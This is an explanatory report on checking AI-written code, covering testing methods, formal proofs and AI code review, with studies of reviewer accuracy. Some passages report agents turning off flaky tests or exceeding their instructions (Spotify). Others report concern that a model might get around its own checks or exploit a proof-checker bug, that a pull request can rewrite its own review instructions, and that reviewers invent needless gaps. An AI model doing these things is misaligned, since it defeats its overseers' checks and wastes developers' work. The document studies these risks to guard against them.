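AI models can propose properties from a function's documentation and existing tests. Anthropic had an agent do this for more than 100 popular Python packages. It found a real bug in `numpy.random.wald`, a function that generates random numbers, but suggested the wrong fix. The cause was a numerically unstable calculation, in which small rounding errors grow large. An input that breaks a valid property is good evidence of a defect even when the agent's explanation is wrong.

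### Fuzzing

A fuzzer doesn't need the requirement, because it looks for crashes and hardly any program is supposed to crash. It would never report the refund defect, since paying out 500 dollars doesn't crash anything. It might pass the text "abc" as the amount, which would crash the function because Python can't compare text with a number. That crash matters only if the shop's other code could send text.

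False alarms of this kind are common when AI models write the small programs, called drivers, that connect a fuzzer to a function. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) describes two remedies, tested on 1,500 functions. One restricts the driver to inputs the function is meant to accept. The other examines the code that calls the function to see whether the crash could happen in real use.

Fuzzing does badly on bugs that produce wrong output. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 such bugs in older versions of four projects, including the database SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 had to submit an input for which the faulty and corrected versions gave different results. Given only the source code, the model found none of the bugs by directing a fuzzer, 11 by reviewing the code and eight by writing informal correctness proofs.

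Anthropic's researchers then told the model which rule each program was supposed to follow. This made a large difference to code review, which now found 20 of the 21 bugs, and to informal proofs, which found all 21. Fuzzing still found only one, probably because the inputs that break such rules are hard to reach even for someone who knows the rule.

### Differential testing

A second program can supply expected results for any number of inputs. If another agent wrote the refund function from the requirement, with `>=`, the two versions would give different results only for an unapproved refund of 500 dollars. As in property-based testing, the generator would have to produce that amount to reveal the difference. Somebody would also have to check the requirement, because the difference doesn't show which version is right.

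Testing unusual cases is the most productive way to find bugs. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*, which describes a tool for comparing virtual machines, notes that some kinds of bug tend to be hidden in edge cases of the specification those machines implement.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) includes an exercise with two programs that read the tags at the top of a document. The expected output, written in advance, has two groups of tags as separate lists. One program wrongly turns each group into a single piece of text, and comparing the outputs exposes the mistake. In a variation, both programs make that mistake, so their outputs match and only the expected output reveals it. The article advises against regenerating expected output from a program's results just to make a check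 pass.

Two programs from the same source are more likely to contain the same mistake. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Sion and April, even program versions that people had developed independently tended to fail together. Two copies of the same AI model also share their training, so they may misread an unclear sentence in the same way.

### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for any input worth testing. For example, a person can't easily tell whether a route planner has found the shortest route across a country, but they do know that closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter. A metamorphic test runs the planner before and after the closure and checks that the second route is no shorter than the first.

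Two relations apply to the refund function. Raising the amount should never change "held" to "paid", and adding approval should never change "paid" to "held". Checking them would expose a reversed comparison, which would hold a refund of 100 dollars and pay one of 900. But the faulty function satisfies both relations, and so would one with a limit of 5,000 dollars, because neither relation specifies the limit.

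### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input. Someone writes the requirement as a theorem about the program, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and then a person or an AI model proves it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

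For the refund function, the theorem would be

for every amount a ≥ 500, process_refund(a, False) = "held"

Nobody can prove this, because it is false when a is 500. But an agent that wrote the theorem after reading the code might write a > 500 instead. That theorem is true, so the kernel would accept its proof, but the shop would still lose money. So people have to judge whether the theorem states the requirement.

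Models are fairly good at writing theorems when the task is clear. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude Code write formal specifications for a benchmark of programming problems. They considered the specifications arguably valid for 98.8 percent of the problems, but the benchmark's own check also accepted them for only 81.3 percent. Whether a specification is right can therefore be disputed even for short exercises.

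It also matters whether the theorem is about the code itself or a model of it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules for account balances on a blockchain. The engineers began before any code existed, and trying to prove that accounts could always cover their fees exposed a flaw in the design within weeks. At that stage the proof was about a mathematical model of the rules, so the real code could still have differed from it. The engineers later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way as the model.

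Many projects use testing to connect a proved model to the code that runs. Amazon Web Services proved security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then used differential testing to compare the model with the production code, according to Lean's project page. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply, has a slow verifier backed by a proof and a fast one for daily use, and the two agreed on every test. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the research paper, the Lean version and the running code may still differ, so a person must compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

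A proof can also rest on unproved assumptions. Lean accepts without proof any statement that the programmer labels an axiom. When the Ethereum Foundation audited an announcement that a virtual machine was "formally verified", it listed the developers' assumptions, including that certain lookup tables and the machine's memory handling were correct. Anyone who receives a proof should ask for a list of its assumptions.

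An incomplete proof effort can still help find bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the fixes but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and under what assumptions.

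### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described the largest set of such proofs for existing software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each of which feeds data into the library through a particular entry point. Claude turned these tests into theorems, so a proof covers every input the fuzzer could try rather than just a sample.

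EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof for each entry point that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time.

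According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, so the Rocq checker examines it. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

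Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison shows how much less work it now takes to write proofs, but seL4's proofs establish that its code does what a detailed specification requires and that it enforces its security rules. Claude's proofs establish only that the test programs don't crash, so a refund library that paid out every request could pass the same kind of check.

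### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking much more than the steps of the proof.

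They began with the statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. In ordinary notation it is

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here s is a complex number and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. People had to judge whether this line and the definitions it uses express the hypothesis, but they didn't have to judge the 17 million lines.

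They also had to make sure that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar one under the same name. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib's definitions, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records further checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code. These showed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one and that the proof relied on only the three standard axioms.

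Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The export contains only data, so malicious instructions in the original code couldn't interfere with the checkers. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Joachim Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models led to a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

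Some runs ended without a verdict. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they didn't support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded that they had declined the proof rather than rejected it. A third checker hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules, but those five passed once he raised the limit. Counting these results as failures would have meant reporting problems with a correct proof.

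### Accepting code without reading it

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without reading it because experts had agreed on a short statement beforehand, the theorem covered the entire claim, and whoever wrote the proof did not control the checkers. Few software projects have a requirement that precise, but some come close enough for tests to replace most reading of the code.

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, his program that splits computer commands into their parts. Agents write nearly all of its code. His AI assistant Netclaw, which has thousands of active installations, uses those parts to decide which commands it may run without asking the user. Stannard rarely reads the code, although a mistake in it could let Netclaw run a command that nobody approved.

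He gives several reasons for this. The task is narrow, since the program describes the structure of a command without judging whether it is safe, and can decline to analyse one that is too complex. After each change, the program can be checked against thousands of commands with expected results in under a minute. Most of the original examples came from real use. Stannard also controls Netclaw, so he can find new failures within a day or two and add them to the collection.

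The collection can't include every possible command, and Stannard says regressions do occur. He finds the arrangement workable but gives no failure rate, so his account doesn't establish how safe it is. He still reads the guide for programmers who use ShellSyntaxTree and watches for commands that Netclaw should have recognised. He thinks people should read most AI-written code, especially in applications that handle user data, passwords and connections to other systems.

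The refund function is narrow and takes little work to check. If it satisfied both properties for every possible amount, the shop could accept it without reading the code. The payment system around it is harder to check, because it might send the same refund twice after a lost connection or accept an approval from someone who isn't a manager.

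## Setting up a review by another AI model

A model reviewer can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a payment system sending the same refund twice. The problems it can find depend on what the person setting up the review shows it, asks it to check and lets it do.

### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the shop gives a second model the refund function and asks, "Are there any bugs in this code?" The function holds unapproved refunds above 500 dollars and pays the rest. That is a plausible rule for a shop, so nothing in the code looks wrong. The reviewer may raise the question of whether the limit should include 500, but the code doesn't contain the answer, and the reviewer might just as easily raise negative amounts instead.

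A reviewer that also has the requirement can compare "or more" with `>`. This request supplies the requirement and specifies what to report:

```
Requirement: "Refunds of 500 dollars or more need a manager's approval."

Review process_refund in refunds.py against this requirement.
Do not change any files.

Report only inputs for which the function breaks the requirement.
For each one, give:
- the input, what the function returns and what it should return
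- the line of code responsible
- the words of the requirement that it breaks

List separately any cases that the requirement does not settle.
If you find no problems, say so and list the inputs you considered.
```

A correct reply would report that `process_refund(500, False)` returns "paid" but should return "held", because `>` leaves out the "or more". Anyone can confirm this by running the call.

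The request should quote the shop's own words, because a summary by the agent could repeat its misreading.

Other inputs can help too, but each has a drawback:

| Input | What it adds for the refund function | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The changed code | Leaves out the code that calls the function |
| Requirement | The words "or more" | May be vague or incomplete |
| Repository | Whether other code passes amounts in dollars or cents | Contains much that is irrelevant |
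| Test results | The absence of a test at 500 dollars | Three passes may look like proof |
| Author's reasoning | Why the agent chose `>` | May pass the agent's misreading on to the reviewer |

Adding context to the prompt can make a review worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as test signatures.

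OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, as a reviewer, caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. Reviewing only the diff was faster.

The two results are compatible if the effect of the extra material depends on its relevance. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes cases where a search tool added irrelevant code to the prompt. The reviewers then reliably caught only problems visible in the diff itself, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. The paper favours agents that look up code as they need it.

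How much added context helps may also depend on what the reviewing model is asked to report. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding nearby and similar code raised a measure of review quality by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue and by 1.16 points when it named only the main one.

### Fresh contexts

Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a fresh context so that Claude isn't biased toward code it has just written. In Claude Code, the reviewer can run as a subagent, a helper that has its own context and receives only the diff and the criteria. It returns its findings to the original session, which can fix the problems and request another review.

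The evidence for reviewing in a fresh session is weaker than the advice suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Reviews were scored with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for second reviews in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, close enough to the fresh-session score that the difference could easily be due to chance. A fresh session looks better than repeated self-review, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats reviewing once in the original session.

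The fresh reviewers in that comparison saw only the finished work. When Song also gave them the original request, they scored 23.8 percent, though this difference could also be due to chance. The shop still has reason to give the reviewer its requirement. The refund function is wrong only because of what the shop asked for, while many of Song's planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, are visible without the request.

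### The same model or another

For a single review, a different model may not help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models from other companies on the same planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 didn't score significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original session.

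Mixing models looked more useful with two reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two by Claude found 42.7 percent. But two by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The totals also varied a lot between runs. The software that matched findings to errors may have undercounted Claude's findings, because many of its reviews were in English and the list of errors was in Korean.

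Some products don't let customers choose the reviewing model. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, Copilot code review selects a model automatically and doesn't disclose which one, so customers can't tell whether it also wrote the code. At OpenAI, the Codex agents that write and review code use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues therefore watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, partly by comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in code written by Codex and in code written by people.

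### What counts as a finding

A reviewer needs to be told what to report. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An agent that acts on every finding adds unnecessary layers of code, as well as tests for cases that can't happen. For the refund function, the reviewer might propose currency conversion, a log of refused refunds and a settings file for the limit. Anthropic recommends asking the reviewer only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, and treating everything else as optional.

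OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* uses a similar prompt to request only actionable problems that the change introduced, with severe ones first. The reviewer gives each finding a priority and a confidence score, then judges whether the whole patch is correct.

Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

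Here C_saved is the cost that a correct finding saves, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the cost of the harm if it is wrong. Suppose a finding has a 60 percent chance of being right and would save the shop 50 dollars. Checking it takes 5 dollars' worth of someone's time, and a false alarm causes 10 dollars' worth of needless changes. Reporting the finding is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 21 dollars. If correcting a spelling mistake in a comment saves only 1 dollar, it isn't worth a 5-dollar check, even when the reviewer is certain about the mistake.

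OpenAI accepts that its deployed reviewer will miss some defects so that it raises fewer false alarms. When automated checks grade a model's code during training, OpenAI prefers to catch as many errors as possible, because no developer has to read each alarm.

Projects can set their own limits. Anthropic's managed Code Review service reads a file called REVIEW.md, where a team can define which problems are important, list files to skip and cap the number of minor comments. The team can also ask for only important findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through repeated rounds of style comments.

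A reviewing model is less likely to invent gaps when it is asked a narrow question. In one example from Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), the model checks that error logs include a request's ID but not its contents, and it must give the file and line of every violation.

### Tools and evidence

A reviewer that can run the program can test for suspected problems. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a reviewing agent that opens browsers, runs commands and sends web requests to try out changed behaviour as a user would. The agent's report contains the commands, their output, screenshots and a verdict. If the agent can't verify something after trying several quite different approaches, it reports what it couldn't verify.

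Letting the reviewer run tools also creates risks, because it may execute code that nobody has approved. OpenAI's guide gives the reviewer read-only access to files. When the review runs on GitHub, the set-up also removes administrator rights so that the reviewer can't read the secret key for its own OpenAI account.

The work under review can also influence the reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an agent's pull request change the instructions for its own review. A person should check the diff for such changes before relying on the review.

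A reviewer's findings need evidence as much as the original work does. Anthropic suggests requiring every statement about how code behaves to cite a file and line rather than rely on a function's name. For example, a function called `check_approval` might never check who gave the approval. Readers can use the citation to find the relevant line, though the reviewer can still misread it.

A second step can filter the findings before anyone reads them. In Anthropic's managed service, several agents look for different kinds of problem, and a verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic says its more thorough cloud review, ultrareview, independently reproduces every problem before reporting it. Such filtering reduces false alarms but can't catch a defect that all the agents missed.

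### Five forms of review

**Scoring against a rubric.** The reviewer grades the work on a list of criteria. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a separate agent does the grading, and work that fails goes back for correction. "Holds every unapproved refund of 500 dollars or more" is a useful criterion because the answer is yes or no. If the criterion were "handles refunds well, from 1 to 10", a score of 8 wouldn't show the agent what to fix.

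**Comparing two candidates.** This helps when agents have produced several versions, such as one with `>` and one with `>=`. The reviewer only judges which version is better, so if both use `>`, the winner will still pay out 500 dollars without approval. Song mentions that models can also favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. The shop can ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and disregard the answer if it changes.

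You can ask the reviewer to search for defects, as in the request for the refund function and the review products from Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. A search can find problems that nobody thought to ask about, but an empty list of findings doesn't show what the reviewer considered, which is why the refund request also calls for the inputs.

**Trying to refute the result.** The reviewer receives a specific claim, such as "this function holds every unapproved refund of 500 dollars or more", and looks for a counterexample. Anthropic recommends giving this job to a fresh model so that the agent doesn't grade its own work. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing correct code often requires a broad search, while showing that code is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen checks. A single call with an unapproved refund of exactly 500 dollars can disprove the claim above. If the reviewer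 finds no counterexample, the claim may still be false.

The reviewing model can write deterministic tests, and running them shows whether the code passes. The expected results in these tests can still be wrong, as they can in the agent's own tests, so the reviewer should take them from the requirement and not from the code.

A defect found in review can be turned into a test. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises having the agent reproduce the bug as a test, confirm that the test fails for the expected reason and save it before the repair. The shop could do this with the reviewer's finding about 500 dollars. A person would then only need to compare one expected result with the requirement.

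### Advice, vetoes and approvals

Most code review products only give advice by default. Anthropic's managed review never blocks a merge by itself, though it publishes a count of findings by severity, which a company's own software can use to decide whether to block the merge. Copilot's reviews don't normally count toward a project's required approvals, but GitHub is testing a feature that lets Copilot give approvals that count the same as a colleague's.

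Spotify lets a model reviewer veto changes made by its coding agents. *Background Coding Agents* describes the company's 2025 system, in which agents change thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify worried most about changes that pass the automated tests but do the wrong thing, because people have trouble spotting them among so many changes.

The system chooses deterministic checks to suit each component. For example, if it finds a `pom.xml` file, it uses Maven, a tool that builds Java programs. The agent can request a check while it works, but it has no information about how the check works and receives only a short message about the result. All the relevant checks run again before the agent can open a pull request.

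Spotify's model reviewer runs after the build, the tests and the other checks, and receives the diff and the original prompt. Spotify added it because some agents went beyond the prompt, for example by restructuring code or turning off flaky tests. Tests may well pass after such changes, but a reviewer can identify them by comparing the diff with the prompt.

Over thousands of sessions, the reviewer vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected course in half of those cases, which left about one session in eight uncorrected. Spotify had not yet evaluated the reviewer itself, so we don't know how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes got through.

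A veto and an approval also have different consequences when the reviewer is wrong. If Spotify's reviewer misses a defect, the pull request still opens for engineers to review, as it would have without the reviewer. If Copilot approves a defective change in a project that requires only one approval, the rules may not require anyone else to review it.

### Prices and durations

Reviews cost anywhere from a few cents to 25 dollars, according to figures that the providers published in 2026:

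| Service | Price per review | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $15 to $25 on average | 20 minutes on average |
| Anthropic ultrareview | Typically $5 to $25 after any free runs | Typically 5 to 15 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot, Lite | About $0.05 to $1, plus computing time | Not given |
| GitHub Copilot, Balanced | About $0.25 to $5, plus computing time | Not given |
| Cursor Bugbot | $1.00 to $1.50 on average | About 90 seconds on average |

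The Bugbot price comes from Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (May 2026), and the duration comes from its *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (June 2026). If Cursor passed the whole 22% saving on to customers, an average review would now cost about 78 cents to $1.17, but its help page, *Bugbot usage-based billing*, still gave the older range in August.

The number of reviews can affect the total cost more than the price of each one. If an agent keeps uploading new versions of a pull request and Anthropic's managed service reviews it five times, the reviews would cost 75 to 125 dollars in total at the average price. A team can choose to run only one automatic review per pull request. Cursor has a setting to review only what has changed since the last review.

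Some services also let customers pay for a more thorough review. In Cursor's internal runs, Bugbot's high-effort setting found 35 percent more bugs, and developers still fixed 80 percent of the bugs it reported. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with even a small budget caught a large share of the serious problems in their test, and that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But their test contained only problems people had already confirmed, so the reviewer got no credit for finding new ones.

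All these durations are short compared with the usual wait for a colleague. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review on the company's internal projects was often several hours. GitHub tells customers to check Copilot's feedback and add a human review, so a team that follows this advice gets comments sooner but still has to wait for a person.

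## How reliable a model reviewer is

Spotify's model reviewer vetoed about a quarter of agent sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the vetoes were correct. Measuring the reviewer's accuracy requires giving it a mix of sound work and work with known defects, then counting its mistakes.

### Measuring a reviewer

The test cases fall into two groups, one with planted defects and one without, and the reviewer doesn't know which is which. Three figures describe the result:

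share caught = defective cases flagged ÷ all defective cases

false-alarm rate = sound cases flagged ÷ all sound cases

agreement = cases that get the same verdict on every run ÷ all cases

The shop could collect 20 small functions, each in a correct version and a version with one mistake, and have the model review each version five times. One version of the refund function would use `>=` and the other would use `>`. If the model flagged both versions, the shop would know that the model hadn't found the defect.

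*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a system whose agents write tools for analysing X-ray telescope data. Zhou planted 65 defects, such as invented values, a reversed sign and tests that couldn't fail, and prepared 69 sound changes as controls. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects. The model reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47 but also rejected 40 of the 69 controls.

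A reviewer that objects to most things will reject many defective cases for the wrong reason. Zhou therefore had another model compare the stated reasons with the planted defects. The stated reason matched the planted defect in 44 of the 46 rejections.

Zhou then tried eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects and raised the most false alarms. In all 113 of their false alarms, they judged the tests inadequate, and most of these objections were about real weaknesses. So a false alarm in such an experiment can be a fair criticism of work the experimenter considered good enough. Zhou kept the strictest model because a false alarm only leads to another attempt by the coding agent and another review.

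### Why accuracy misleads when defects are rare

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it depends heavily on how common defects are. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, of which 20 are defective:

| Reviewer | Defects caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% | None raised |
| Catches 80%, with a 10% false-alarm rate | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% | 14% |
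| Has the same rates as Zhou's reviewer | About 20 of 20 | About 568 of 980 | 43% | 3% |

The useless reviewer has the highest accuracy. The last column matters most to the person reading the alarms. If d is the share of work that is defective, r the share caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = rd ÷ (rd + f(1 − d))

For the reviewer in the middle row, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14 percent. If half of the changes were defective, it would be 89 percent. Test sets usually contain far more defects than everyday work does, so this share may be lower in everyday work than in a test. The share of defects caught and the false-alarm rate change less, as long as the test cases resemble the real work.

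A pass from this reviewer still lowers the chance that a change is defective from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

### How many cases a test needs

A reviewer that catches 18 of 20 planted defects has a measured detection rate of 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 97 percent. Running the same 20 cases five times shows how consistent the verdicts are, but it doesn't produce 100 independent cases, because the reviewer may miss the same two defects every time.

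*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four review set-ups on eight cases to see whether one caught more planted defects without making more errors. The apparent advantage disappeared once Kwon accounted for the fact that findings from the same case aren't independent, and the differences between repeated runs were larger than the effect.

The software that scores the reviews needs a test too. Kwon gave the scorer 12 fabricated claims and 12 real ones. It rejected all the fabricated claims and none of the real ones.

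### Sion and April's comparison of verifiers

Sion and April ran the most carefully planned comparison of reviewers, registering their main hypotheses and their analysis beforehand. Their reviewers, which they call verifiers, wrote tests instead of giving an opinion, so the study measures how well a model finds evidence against a program.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services, each from a specification with ten requirements, along with its own tests. Sion and April designed the first service, which handles documents and payments. To avoid favouring their own theory, they had other AI models design the remaining two, for room bookings and equipment loans. The three services had 46 planted faults in total (14, 17 and 15). Each fault was one small edit to a correct program, and each faulty program still passed a basic set of tests that the builder could see.

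A verifier in a fresh context then worked in two phases. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, and the researchers froze those tests. It then read the code and added more tests, including some to kill up to six surviving mutants. Other set-ups used only one phase, or replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran everything five times for each service.

A fault counted as detected if at least one valid test failed on the faulty program but passed on the correct one, so a verifier couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

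| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | None |
| Same model, first phase only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| Same model, second phase only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
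| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

The same-model verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, detected one less often, and tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). Because of the ties, the result depends on only 12 faults, and the two did not differ on the loans service.

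The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests didn't cover some of the subtler behaviour it had got right. For example, the payment service accepts a key with each request so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied the key to the user, as the specification requires. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another did the same with the markers that divide long lists into pages. The builder's tests detected neither fault in five runs, while the two-phase verifier detected them in 6 of 10 chances.

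The two-phase Claude verifier made most of its detections with the tests it wrote in the first phase, before it saw the code. Of its 220 detections, 186 came from both sets of tests, 27 only from the first set, and seven only from the tests it wrote after seeing the code. The first phase was also better at exposing gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. In the first phase of all five runs, the verifier asked whether an empty payment key was valid, which the builder never asked.

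### Wrong tests and blocked programs

Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests had wrong expected results. At first, 7 to 11 percent had seemed invalid, but most of those had failed only because of the fault in the researchers' test runner. The runner's fault hardly affected the comparison of detection rates. After the researchers ran the affected tests properly, the builder's tests detected 196 of 230 possible cases (46 faults in five runs), the two-phase Claude verifier's detected 221 and GPT-5.5's detected 200.

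The correction had a much larger effect on whether the verifiers accepted or blocked a program. The builder's finished programs were all correct, so every block was a false alarm. The two-phase Claude verifier blocked 14 of the 15 programs before the correction and eight after it. GPT-5.5 missed more faults but raised fewer false alarms, blocking four programs before the correction and none after it.

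When a gate requires every test to pass, a small error rate per test becomes a large error rate for the suite. If each test independently has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 tests will contain at least one wrong test about half the time (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50 percent). Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode. A person could settle such a dispute quickly if the gate showed the test rather than only the word "block".

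The study can't show how many faulty programs the gate would have stopped, because the builder never delivered one. The planted faults may also differ from the mistakes that agents make in larger projects.

### What one pair of models can't settle

GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none (p = 0.0005), although a reviewer from another company might be expected to miss different faults. Sion and April warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing provider, because GPT-5.5 may also be worse at this kind of testing. It used just over half as many tokens as the same-model verifier, which might partly explain its result.

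In a better experiment, each model would build the services and then verify both sets. If Claude detected more faults regardless of which model built the program, the difference would be due to ability. If each model detected more faults in the other's work, independence would be the more likely explanation. Either result would apply only to those two models, and a general claim about providers would require testing several models from each.

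### Errors that models share

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches errors the first one misses. Models from different companies share many errors, which limits this benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or underlying design, and between models that are individually more accurate. Song notes that on one leaderboard in the study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

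Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

Song's planted errors make it possible to estimate how much this matters for reviews. In one set of runs, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If finding an error had been independent for the two models, they would together have found

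150 × (56/150 + 64/150 − 56/150 × 64/150) ≈ 96 errors

Together, the two reviewers found 85 errors and missed the other 65. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to find, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily come from similar training.

Reviews by two different models overlap less than two reviews by the same model. Two fresh Claude sessions had 52 percent of their combined findings in common, compared with 46 percent for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37 percent for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last figure may be low partly because Gemini found fewer errors.

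### Models judging their own output

Researchers have long suspected that models favour their own work, but a model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is good. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The models didn't write any text, so the judges couldn't recognise a writing style.

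Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers found no overall self-preference after they adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They also cite research that attributes almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

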